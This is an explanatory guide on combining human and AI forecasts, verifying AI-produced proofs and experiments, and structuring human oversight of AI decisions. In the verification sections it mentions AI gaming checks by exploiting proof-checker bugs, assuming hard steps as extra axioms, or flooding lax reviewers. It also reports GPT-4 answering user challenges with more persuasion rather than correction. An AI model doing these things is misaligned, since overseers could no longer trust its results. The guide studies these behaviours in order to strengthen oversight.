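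### Forecasting events that have not happened before

Forecasting contests test whether AI can predict events that have no close precedent. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals on the forecasting platform Metaculus finished only 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of them still beat every individual bot in summer 2026. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding weaker forecasters can easily reduce accuracy more than their variety improves it.

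A tie makes the weighting simple. When h equals a, the best weight is 50% at any correlation below 1, and the merged error is

h × √((1 + r) / 2).

Merging two estimates reduces the error by 13% when their errors have a correlation of 0.5, but by less than 3% when the correlation is 0.9. Two teams with the same score may have made the same mistakes or quite different ones, so their scores alone don't show whether merging their estimates would be worthwhile.

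AI forecasts sometimes seem to overlap heavily with what people already believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute notes that it last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and extrapolated from them. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price reflects their combined view. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous critic, points out in *The Copier Line* that the forecasters in this benchmark received the market price. None of those with enough results to test reliably beat it.

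Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that an AI that follows markets will change its forecast when they overreact to news. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the point matters for merging because if a manager and an AI both start from the same market price, averaging their estimates mostly counts that price twice. The company should ask the AI for a forecast that doesn't use the market price.

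Direct tests of combined forecasts are less common. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) set up markets on whether 30 published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Some markets had only software traders, which had learned from 402 earlier repetitions, while mixed markets added researchers from the relevant field. The mixed markets matched or outperformed the software-only ones in four of six fields, but not in marketing or education.

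That is mildly encouraging, but each field had only five findings. Chocolate Lobster (a pseudonym), Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* that 97 researchers took part in April 2023, and that only three fields also had a market without software. The experiment therefore shows more about adding people to AI than the reverse. Traders could also see the price as it moved, so their views weren't independent.

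Chakravorti and colleagues cite other tests closer to business planning. In ship refits, combining experts' estimates with AI predictions gave more accurate task durations. In a bakery, AI support made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but sales fell. Even with a more accurate forecast, a bakery still has to decide how much waste to accept to avoid empty shelves. They also cite an experiment by Andreas Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but could make the crowd's combined answer worse, because people's answers became too similar. This is a good reason to collect human estimates before anyone sees the AI's.

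### A procedure for merging

1. Write a question that has a definite answer by a fixed date.
2. Choose the merging rule before anyone has made an estimate.
3. Have the person record an estimate and the main facts behind it without seeing the AI's.
4. Give the AI the question and the relevant records, but not the person's estimate or opinions, and ask for its main facts too.
5. Have somebody else compare the two lists of facts for overlap and apply the rule.
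6. Record all three figures and, later, the outcome.

Equal weights are a reasonable starting rule if neither the person nor the AI is clearly better and their facts mostly differ. Once about thirty questions have outcomes, the company can switch to the formula. If the person knows something the AI could use, such as a supplier's warning, the company can add it to the records and run the AI again, but the two estimates will probably overlap more afterwards.

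Choosing the rule in advance matters because someone who sets the weights after seeing the estimates can sometimes choose the decision. Take the launch described earlier, which would bring in £10 million if it succeeded and cost £3 million if it failed, and so breaks even at a 23% chance of success. The manager's estimate is 15% and the AI's is 30%. Equal weights give a combined estimate of 22.5%, so the company should cancel, but weights of 30% for the manager and 70% for the AI give 25.5%, so it should launch.

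The company can check for problems before outcomes are known by tracking the gap between the two estimates. After removing any constant difference between them, the gap's typical size is √(h² + a² − 2rha). If the human's typical error (h) is 10 points and the AI's (a) is 8, the gap is typically 12.8 points when the errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), but only 6 when their correlation is 0.8. If the gap halves and neither party has become more accurate, people are probably looking at the AI's estimate first or working from the same material, and merging no longer helps.

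## Check results by proof, experiment or expert review

How much of a search an organisation can leave to AI depends largely on how long it takes to check the results. In mathematics, a computer can check some results in minutes. An AI can give the kettle company a thousand product ideas in an afternoon, but the company needs three months to find out whether customers keep using one of them.

Suppose each candidate costs g to produce and c to check, and a share p of the candidates are good. One confirmed result then costs, on average,

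(g + c) / p.

Suppose an AI produces candidates for £1 each, and one in a hundred is good. If a computer can check each candidate for £1, a confirmed result costs £200, and the AI can test and reject bad candidates without supervision. If each check is a £200 laboratory test, a confirmed result costs £20,100. If each check is a £20,000 customer trial, it costs about £2 million, so people have to discard most of the weak candidates before testing. Making the candidates free would save only £100 per confirmed result in each case.

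The check also has to be hard to fool. If a reviewer passes 5% of bad work, an AI that submits twenty bad attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰).

### Records that anyone can check

Elliptic curves are equations such as y² = x³ + 17, and mathematicians look for solutions in whole numbers or fractions. The points (−2, 3), (−1, 4) and (4, 9) all solve this one. All three lie on the line y = x + 5, and because a line through two solutions leads to a third, at most two of them are independent. A curve's rank is, roughly, the number of independent solutions from which all the others follow.

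Between August and November 2026, searches with AI raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Bischoff, in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, reports that Claude took days to beat a record that mathematicians had spent years on. Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record back in October, as theHigherGeometer (2026) announced on the social network Mathstodon.

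*Rank ≥ 32*, a web page about an elliptic curve, gives the curve's equation and 32 points. Anyone can check the points without trusting the finder or knowing how the search worked. They substitute each point into the equation, then compute a number called the regulator, which is zero if any point depends on the others. *Curve #302*, on the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard, gives a regulator of about 5.5 × 10³⁹ for a rank-31 curve from August, so none of that curve's listed points depends on the others. The 32 points prove only that the first curve's rank is at least 32. To show that it is exactly 32, mathematicians have to assume unproved conjectures.

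The check was so easy that people could leave the searching to software, but people had supplied the method twenty years earlier. The records are therefore good evidence that AI can quickly exploit a human technique, but much weaker evidence that it can invent one.

### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

Most theorems can't be checked by substituting a list of numbers, so a person or an AI can write the theorem and its proof as code in a language called Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the earlier ones.

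Writing the code for a formal proof used to be the laborious part. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project in 2024 to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, and expected it to take years. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, finished a formal proof of 13 million lines in 11 days. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

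In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Buzzard explains what to ask about a Lean proof, especially one that an AI wrote. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, summarises his four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem people care about?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Machines can deal with the last three, but somebody has to read the statement to check the first. Buzzard's example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the coded statement is false. Lean will still compile the statement, though it would reject any proof of it. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone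 wrote that n must be both at least 3 and less than 3, no such n would exist, so the statement would be vacuously true and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

A formal statement can also be correct but cover less than the paper does. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and Buzzard found that for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume that the main theorem had been checked.

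The effort needed to read a formal statement varies enormously. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 lines of new definitions. Axiom, an AI company, has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all of those lines.

A Lean proof may also differ from the written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't follow the argument in the paper. It also argues that, in general, translating mathematics faithfully into Lean is harder than predicting whether any given program will ever stop, which no computer can do. A person can still check one particular short statement. If that statement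 correctly translates the theorem, the theorem is proved, but Lean has not checked the written argument that people will read and learn from.

The fourth question became more pressing in 2026, when AI got good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that some people feared an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. He has not yet seen an AI do this without being asked. The usual precaution is to run several independently written checkers, and Breitner has built one that has a mathematical proof that it is reliable.

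### A refutation with no human input

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of n on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about a billion for 30 switches. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. More than 800 papers assumed ETH or a stronger hypothesis.

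AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. According to the provenance statement for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Hexagon, the website that hosts the paper, labels it as mainly AI-generated, with "some parts" understood by people.

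Both labs' papers give a running time of 2^O(n log log n / √log n). Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. A bound refutes ETH only if its exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero as n grows. The table shows this ratio for each bound, ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms.

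| Number of switches | Bound in the paper | Bound in OpenAI's Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2^256 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 2^1,024 | 0.31 | 3.1 |
| 2^65,536 | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| 2^1,048,576 | 0.02 | 0.39 |

Both ratios eventually fall below any fixed c, so both bounds refute the hypothesis. Lean couldn't detect the difference, because it has no access to the result stated in the paper. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared the formal statement with the paper and found that the statement correctly expresses the intended result for the weaker bound. He also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting on any input that could fit in a computer's memory, so the theorem, though important to theorists, won't speed up scheduling software.

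Anthropic left the comparison between its Lean proof and its paper to AI. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that the reviewers were instances of the same models that wrote the proof. Copies of one model are likely to misread a definition in the same way, so this comparison is the weakest part of the check, although Lean's kernel checks the proof itself without them. Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short so that outsiders could read it, and a volunteer, Totó Busnello, has since read the statements from both labs.

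Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had also rebuilt the argument and posted simpler versions that gave up some speed for clarity. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an even simpler refutation that came a month later.

### A proof with months of steering

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and had been open for more than 150 years. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 after months of work with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take about 17 years to read at 40 pages a day.

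Checking the Lean version took a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof after answering all four of Buzzard's questions. The first was easy because Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, so the hardest part of the check had in effect been done years earlier. Dozens of people then compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement in Mathlib.

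*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because an AI could assume the hard part as an extra axiom and prove only the rest. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

A proof in ordinary prose was much harder to check. On the day Alpöge released the other proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Torres recounts that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. AI can thus reduce the work of expert review too, at least when it finds mistakes that a person can then confirm, though a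 report of no mistakes is harder to rely on.

### Choosing, steering and explaining

People had chosen both questions long before any AI worked on them, but they steered the AI's work to very different degrees. Alpöge has described combining two ideas in a simpler setting and guiding Claude to the analogous situation in the full problem, after which Claude got much further than Alpöge had, partly in areas that Alpöge didn't know well. According to Anthropic's account of the ETH result, nobody guided the core search.

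An earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis suggests that Alpöge's guidance helped. Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. When Sumner asked again, about 60 copies of Claude worked for a day and a half, ran thousands of numerical checks and found a new bound on a related question, but did not prove the hypothesis. Alpöge's guided work led to a proof within months. The comparison is loose because the two efforts differed in length and perhaps in the model, and nobody has run the later model for as long without Alpöge.

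An easy check lets people leave a search alone and lose little if it fails, though it doesn't guarantee that the search will succeed. Claude could discard 650 bad ideas without taking up a week of a mathematician's time, and Alpöge could follow vague intuitions because the Lean code would eventually expose any that were wrong.

The work of explaining results remains largely undone. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Lance Fortnow recalls that as a student he checked every step of a difficult proof but couldn't give his adviser the intuition behind it. The whole field is now in that position with the Riemann proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page working guide written with three AI systems, reduces the argument to thirteen numbered hypotheses but doesn't yet prove any of them outright. A company can stop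 at the check if it only wants to know whether a result is true, but somebody has to understand the idea before the company can use it on the next problem.

Some of the kettle company's problems resemble theorems in that software can check proposed solutions. It can confirm in seconds that a circuit board layout obeys every design rule, so an AI can safely try thousands of layouts. An engineer still has to notice when a rule is missing, such as one about exposure to steam.

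### Protein designs in the laboratory

Outside mathematics, checking a result usually takes materials and time. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code, work usually done by specialised biology models. Laboratory tests found evidence that some designs bound to each of the five targets. The overall binding rate was 11%, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

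If 11% of designs bind, a laboratory needs about nine tests on average to find one that does. If the rate were the same for every target and designs succeeded independently, testing 20 designs would give a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.89²⁰). Near-duplicate designs tend to fail together, so reaching the same chance with them would take more tests. An 11% success rate is workable for a laboratory that can run hundreds of tests, but poor when each test takes a month.

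Specialised models helped supply the protein sequences and choose the candidates, so the 11% figure doesn't show how GPT-6.2 would have done without them. To measure what GPT-6.2 added, researchers would run the specialised models alone on the same five targets, then test the same number of designs made with and without GPT-6.2.

A laboratory test can also mislead. Suppose that 9.2% of designs truly bind and the test wrongly reports binding for 2% of the rest. The test would then report binding for 11% of all designs, and about one in six of those results would be false. Repeating the successful tests by a different method would remove most of the false results, and needs far fewer tests than the original screen. Even a confirmed binder would need much more testing before it could become a medicine, which also has to work in the body without doing harm. AI can therefore propose many designs,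 but people have to decide which ones deserve each more expensive test.

### Who guided the search for a new enzyme?

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted to edit genes. Anyone can quickly check that the sequences exist in the databases, but learning what the system does requires laboratory work. Its function was still unknown in early October.

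The dispute is about how the agents found it. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen and calls the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had shared that work with Claude while using the model. Mestre doesn't allege deliberate copying, and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

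Anthropic replied in The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them. If that is right, it rules out the most obvious ways the Copenhagen work could have influenced the search. It doesn't address Mestre's own explanation, because people can steer a search towards a promising family of enzymes without seeing anyone's transcript. Two groups can also find the same thing independently, especially when both search the same public databases.

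Testing the enzymes won't settle this, since they would work equally well whoever had found them. These records would:

- every instruction that people gave the agents, with times, including those for earlier runs that they abandoned
- who chose the databases, the search criteria and the families of enzymes to examine
- all the candidates the agents reported, and who picked this one
- logs showing who could open the Copenhagen transcripts and what data went into the model
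- the Copenhagen team's dated drafts and its conversations with Claude

Outsiders could then run the same model again from the original instructions. If it found the system in eight runs out of ten, the instructions were enough, and outsiders could read them to see how much guidance they contained. If it never found the system, some of the guidance probably came later. Reruns can't rule out a leak through the training data, so the data records matter too.

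A company has its own reason to keep such records. Without them, it may believe that an AI made a discovery alone when an expert had narrowed the search, and leave that expert out of the next project. The ETH paper has the same limitation. Lean can confirm the theorem, but readers have to trust Anthropic that there was "no human input".

### When the AI argues back

Strategies and reports often can't be proved or quickly tested, so an expert has to judge them. The study of GPT-4 users by Steven Randazzo and colleagues suggests that the expert's easiest check, challenging the AI in the same conversation, is a poor one. When consultants questioned its answers, GPT-4 tended to respond with more persuasion instead of a correction.

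Reports of the study mention 244 consultants, 72 people and 132 challenges, which most likely means that 72 of the 244 consultants challenged GPT-4 a total of 132 times, or nearly twice each on average. If so, about seven in ten never challenged it, which may be a bigger problem than how it replied to those who did.

One objection is that the business problem may not have had a single right answer. If two recommendations are both defensible, an AI that argues for its own isn't refusing to correct an error. The researchers scored the consultants' accuracy, which weakens the objection, but some of the challenges may still have been mistaken, and an AI should defend its answer when it is right.

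GPT-4 is also an old model, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how a current model responds to a challenge. The specialists in cause-and-effect statistics mostly repeated their AI agent's arguments, which shows that people still adopt such arguments readily, but nobody in that experiment was challenging an error.

An organisation can test its own model in an afternoon by collecting 20 questions the model answers correctly and 20 it gets wrong, then replying to every answer with the same neutral sentence: "I'm not sure that's right. Please check it." The table shows three invented results.

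| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Model B | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Model C | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Only Model A's response to a challenge helps show whether its first answer was right. Model B changes its answer whenever anyone challenges it, so its corrections aren't evidence that the first answer was wrong, and Model C always keeps its first answer. A test that challenged only wrong answers would rate A and B as equally good.

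An organisation should rely on checks done outside the conversation, whichever model it uses. A reviewer who reads the whole exchange also reads the AI's arguments for its answer, and written reasons can make people less likely to reject an AI's mistakes. Starting a new chat with the same model removes the earlier arguments, but the model is still prone to the same errors.

When experts check the results, their time limits the search. The kettle company's experts have ten hours a week and need half an hour for each proposal, so they can review twenty a week. If the AI produces two hundred, the other 180 will wait or be approved after only a glance. A growing queue and a rejection rate that falls as the queue grows are both early signs that checking is failing.

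### A procedure for each kind of check

For a proof, or anything else that software can check:

1. Before the search, have someone who knows the subject read the formal statement or list of rules, with every definition that isn't in a vetted library.
2. Let the AI search for as long as the budget allows, with the software rejecting its failures.
3. Run the final check on a separate, isolated machine. For a Lean proof, list the axioms, compare the statement with the original and use at least two independent checkers.
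4. If people will build on the result, ask someone outside the project to explain the main idea.

For an experiment:

1. Write down what will count as success, and save the instructions to the AI.
2. Decide how many candidates the laboratory or the market can test, and let people and AI narrow the pool to that number.
3. Mix in a few candidates that should succeed and a few that should fail, and don't tell the testers which they are.
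4. Repeat the successes by a different method.
5. Keep the failed runs and a dated note of each choice a person made.

For expert review:

1. Take the answer out of the conversation and reduce it to a list of claims, each with its source and without the AI's arguments.
2. Give the list to someone who didn't work on it. The reviewer opens the sources and recalculates the figures that matter most.
3. Record any errors before anyone shows them to the AI, so that a persuasive reply can't make them disappear.
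4. Correct the errors in a new conversation, and have the reviewer check the changed claims against the sources again.

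## Decide when a person should review and overrule the AI

Even a company with good checks has to decide which of an AI's decisions a person should review, and what that person may do about them. Human oversight means that a person can review, stop or reverse what an AI recommends or does. More oversight isn't always better, because reviewers also make mistakes and can't pay close attention to everything.

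### Approving, monitoring and setting limits

| | Approving each decision | Monitoring with power to intervene | Setting goals and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Accepts or rejects each decision before it takes effect | Watches the AI work, and stops or corrects it | Decides in advance what the AI should aim for and must not do |
| What this demands | Enough knowledge and time to judge every case | Sustained attention and a quick way to stop the AI | A clear goal and a good idea of what could go wrong |
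| Usual failure | Approving out of habit | Noticing too late | A case that nobody foresaw |

Policy documents often call these arrangements human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. The kettle company could use all three. Approval suits decisions that are rare and hard to undo, such as an £80,000 order for a mould, but it would work poorly for online prices that change every few minutes.

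Monitoring works only if someone notices a problem before it does much damage. If the AI misprices a kettle and the company loses £50 a minute, a person who notices after 40 minutes is too late to prevent a £2,000 loss, however quickly they can stop the AI. A rule against selling below cost would have prevented the loss without anyone watching, but someone would have had to think of it first. On exploratory problems people can't foresee every case, so they need to revisit the goals and limits as they learn more.

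### When review raises accuracy

Let p be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that a reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly reverses. Without review, the AI is right on 1 − p of its decisions. The reviewer adds p × c by fixing errors and takes away (1 − p) × f by spoiling right answers, so review raises accuracy only if

p × c > (1 − p) × f.

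The table works through 1,000 decisions by a reviewer who wrongly reverses 3% of right answers.

| | AI wrong on 10%, reviewer catches 80% | AI wrong on 1%, reviewer catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI alone | 100 | 10 |
| Helpful overrides (errors fixed) | 80 | 5 |
| Harmful overrides (right answers spoiled) | 27 | 30 |
| Errors after review | 47 | 35 |

Reversing 3% of right answers does little harm with the weaker AI but more than triples the number of errors with the better one. At that rate, even a reviewer who caught all ten of the better AI's errors would make the results worse. A reviewer who caught half of them would need to reverse fewer than about one right answer in 200 to improve the results.

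Review raises accuracy exactly when helpful overrides outnumber harmful ones. A company can therefore apply this condition without knowing p, c or f, by checking only the cases where the reviewer overruled the AI and finding out who was right.

Review that lowers accuracy can still be worthwhile if it prevents severe errors. Suppose each review of the better AI takes £5 of staff time and each harmful override costs £200. If reviewing 1,000 decisions fixes five errors but causes about 30 harmful overrides, it costs £5,000 in staff time and about £6,000 in overrides. The review is worthwhile if each of the five errors would have cost more than about £2,200.

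### Why attention costs more as AI improves

The reviewer in the second column also catches a smaller share of errors. *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, gives an economic reason to expect this. According to Wharton's summary, reviewers of a reliable AI spend effort on outputs that are nearly always correct, so the pay needed to keep them vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer.

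Suppose careful checking costs a reviewer £1 of effort per decision and catches 80% of the AI's errors. The company can't see whether the reviewer is checking, so it pays a bonus, B, for every decision that turns out to be right. If the AI is wrong with probability p, checking raises the chance of earning the bonus by 0.8 × p, so it is worth the effort only if 0.8 × p × B is more than £1.

| AI's error rate | Bonus needed for each right decision |
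|---|---|
| 10% | £12.50 |
| 1% | £125 |
| 0.1% | £1,250 |

The company pays this bonus on nearly every decision because nearly all of them are right. At a 1% error rate, if each error costs the company £1,000, careful checking saves it £8 per decision. That is far more than the £1 of effort but far less than the £125 bonus, so the company gives up review that would have been worth the effort. According to Wharton, firms in this position may delay adopting better AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

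In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general result that includes Bastani and Cachon's as a special case. If pay rises by a fixed amount with each right answer, and the reviewer values every extra pound equally, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p as the AI's error rate, p, falls. More elaborate schemes, such as a bonus for a perfect month, also require higher pay as p falls, but Yin, Su and Li prove only that it must grow at least in proportion to log(1/p). When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, 1/p rises tenfold, while log(1/p) rises by only half. A well-designed scheme might therefore need much smaller pay rises as the AI improves.

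The proof depends on several assumptions. The employer can't observe effort, and pay depends only on whether answers are right and can't fall below zero. Reviewers know the AI's error rate, do whatever pays them best, and never change a right answer to a wrong one (so f is zero). The floor on pay matters because if the company could fine reviewers £125 for each error they missed, they would have the same reason to check, and at a 1% error rate a careful reviewer would lose only about 25p per decision on average. Few people would accept such a job, but professional pride and the threat of dismissal have a similar effect. The paradox is therefore more useful as a warning about the limits of bonuses than as a forecast that every reviewer will stop checking.

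### Paying people to find planted errors

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to plant errors in the work and pay a bonus only to reviewers who correct them. Reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones without checking, so they have to check everything. If the company plants errors in 5% of decisions, checking is worthwhile once 0.05 × 0.8 × B is more than £1, so the bonus, B, has to be just over £25. Reviewers earn it on only 4% of decisions, so it costs the company about £1 per decision however good the AI becomes.

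The company can plant errors by altering the AI's output or by reusing real mistakes that people corrected earlier. Real mistakes look more natural, but a very good AI makes few of them. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that the reviewer misses.

Yin and colleagues' full method, which also chooses which cases people should label, cut the budget needed for equally precise estimates by about 80% in simulations with an election survey and 70% in simulations with protein data. The simulations used a formula in place of reviewers, so they don't show how real people would respond. People paid to find errors may start to see errors that aren't there. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the share of right answers that reviewers wrongly reverse rises from 3% to 5%, they would spoil about 20 more right answers in every 1,000 cases, twice the number of errors the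 AI made. A safer scheme would also include answers that the company knows are right, and reduce a reviewer's bonus for reversing one.

Planting errors for reviewers to catch can keep them attentive to facts and calculations, but not to whether the whole plan makes sense. On exploratory problems nobody knows the right strategy, so the company can't plant a wrong one the way it can plant a wrong figure in a market analysis.

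### Reviewers' skill, beliefs and authority

People who are poor at checking may have good reasons of their own to stop. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task personally, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. In their main example the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If the worker notices a share φ of the AI's errors and redoes those tasks, accuracy is

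0.65 + 0.35 × φ × 0.75.

Working with the AI is more accurate than the 75% the worker achieves alone only if the worker notices more than 38% of the AI's errors. Someone who notices fewer would be more accurate without the AI, but might hand over the task anyway. In the example, a right answer is worth 14 units more to the worker than a wrong one. If doing the task takes 4 units of effort, handing it over without checking lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points, so the worker loses 1.4 units and saves 4. The employer values a right answer at 26 units more than a wrong one and bears 30% of the effort, so it loses 2.6 units and saves 1.2.

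In this model, workers hand either all of their work or none of it to the AI, so a small difference in checking ability can determine which they do. The numbers are illustrative, but they give a reason to test how well people find AI errors before making them reviewers, since skill at the task isn't enough.

People's beliefs about the AI also affect how hard they work. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide limited effort among projects. Workers who overrate the AI put too little effort into each project, and over some range of AI capability, a better AI makes the joint result worse. Those who underrate it still benefit from improvements, but more slowly. Telling reviewers the AI's real error rate therefore helps most when they think too highly of it. Correcting reviewers who are too suspicious doesn't always increase the firm's profit,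 because the firm may benefit from their extra effort.

Some field evidence suggests that better AI can make people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review nearly 8,000 résumés with AI of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and assessed applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. The experiment predates current models, and deliberately giving people a worse AI would be an odd remedy. Wharton instead recommends AI with predictable strengths and weaknesses, so that people know when to check its output.

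Leaving the final decision to a person may also help a firm, even when the AI decides better, because having authority motivates the person to pay attention. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* describes this result, which comes from a model by the economist Susan Athey. It applies only where people can find out something useful by trying harder.

### When oversight mainly moves the blame

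In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies may do harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to use. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works.

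In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame and so protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots, who had come to rely on automation, suddenly had to fly a confusing aircraft by hand, and they received much of the blame for the crash.

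The same result can occur in an office without anyone intending it. An analyst who has to approve 300 AI-written safety assessments in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each. When a faulty thermostat is wrongly approved, the record will show the analyst's name, although a manager chose the workload. Wharton calls compulsory review without suitable pay and accountability "the illusion of control without the reality".

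People should therefore be responsible for what they control. The analyst can fairly be held responsible for ignoring a clear warning, but the manager should answer for how much time the analyst had, and whoever chose the AI should answer for errors that no reviewer could have been expected to find. Writing this down before the work starts makes it harder to shift the blame afterwards.

### Oversight for reasons other than accuracy

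The override condition assumes that each decision has a right answer. On exploratory problems, people may disagree about what success means, so a person who overrules the AI may be choosing a goal rather than correcting a mistake. The kettle company's AI might recommend dropping the cheapest kettle because it earns little, and a director might keep it because some customers can't afford another. Nobody can judge whether that override was helpful or harmful until the company decides whether it cares about those customers.

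People also want someone to answer for decisions that affect them. A rejected job applicant can ask a manager for reasons, appeal to someone more senior and perhaps sue. Voters can remove a minister who chose a bad policy. This accountability is a good reason to keep people in charge even where an AI predicts better, and Green's evidence about missed errors doesn't refute it.

These reasons support having people choose the goals, be able to change or withdraw the system, and be responsible for hearing complaints, but they don't justify having someone approve every output. An approval that takes a minute and a half provides little accountability, because the person who gave it can't explain the decision. Where people disagree about what counts as success, the company will probably get more from a long discussion of what the AI should aim for than from spending the same hours approving its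 work.

### What law and policy require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Commission proposed postponing human oversight, among other obligations, according to the law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The amendments are now in force. Systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, must comply by 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The date for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts,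 is August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An AI that ranks the kettle company's job applicants would generally be high-risk, but one that suggests new products would not.

The experiments in earlier sections give some idea of how well people can do what Article 14 has in mind.

| What overseers must be able to do | What experiments found |
|---|---|
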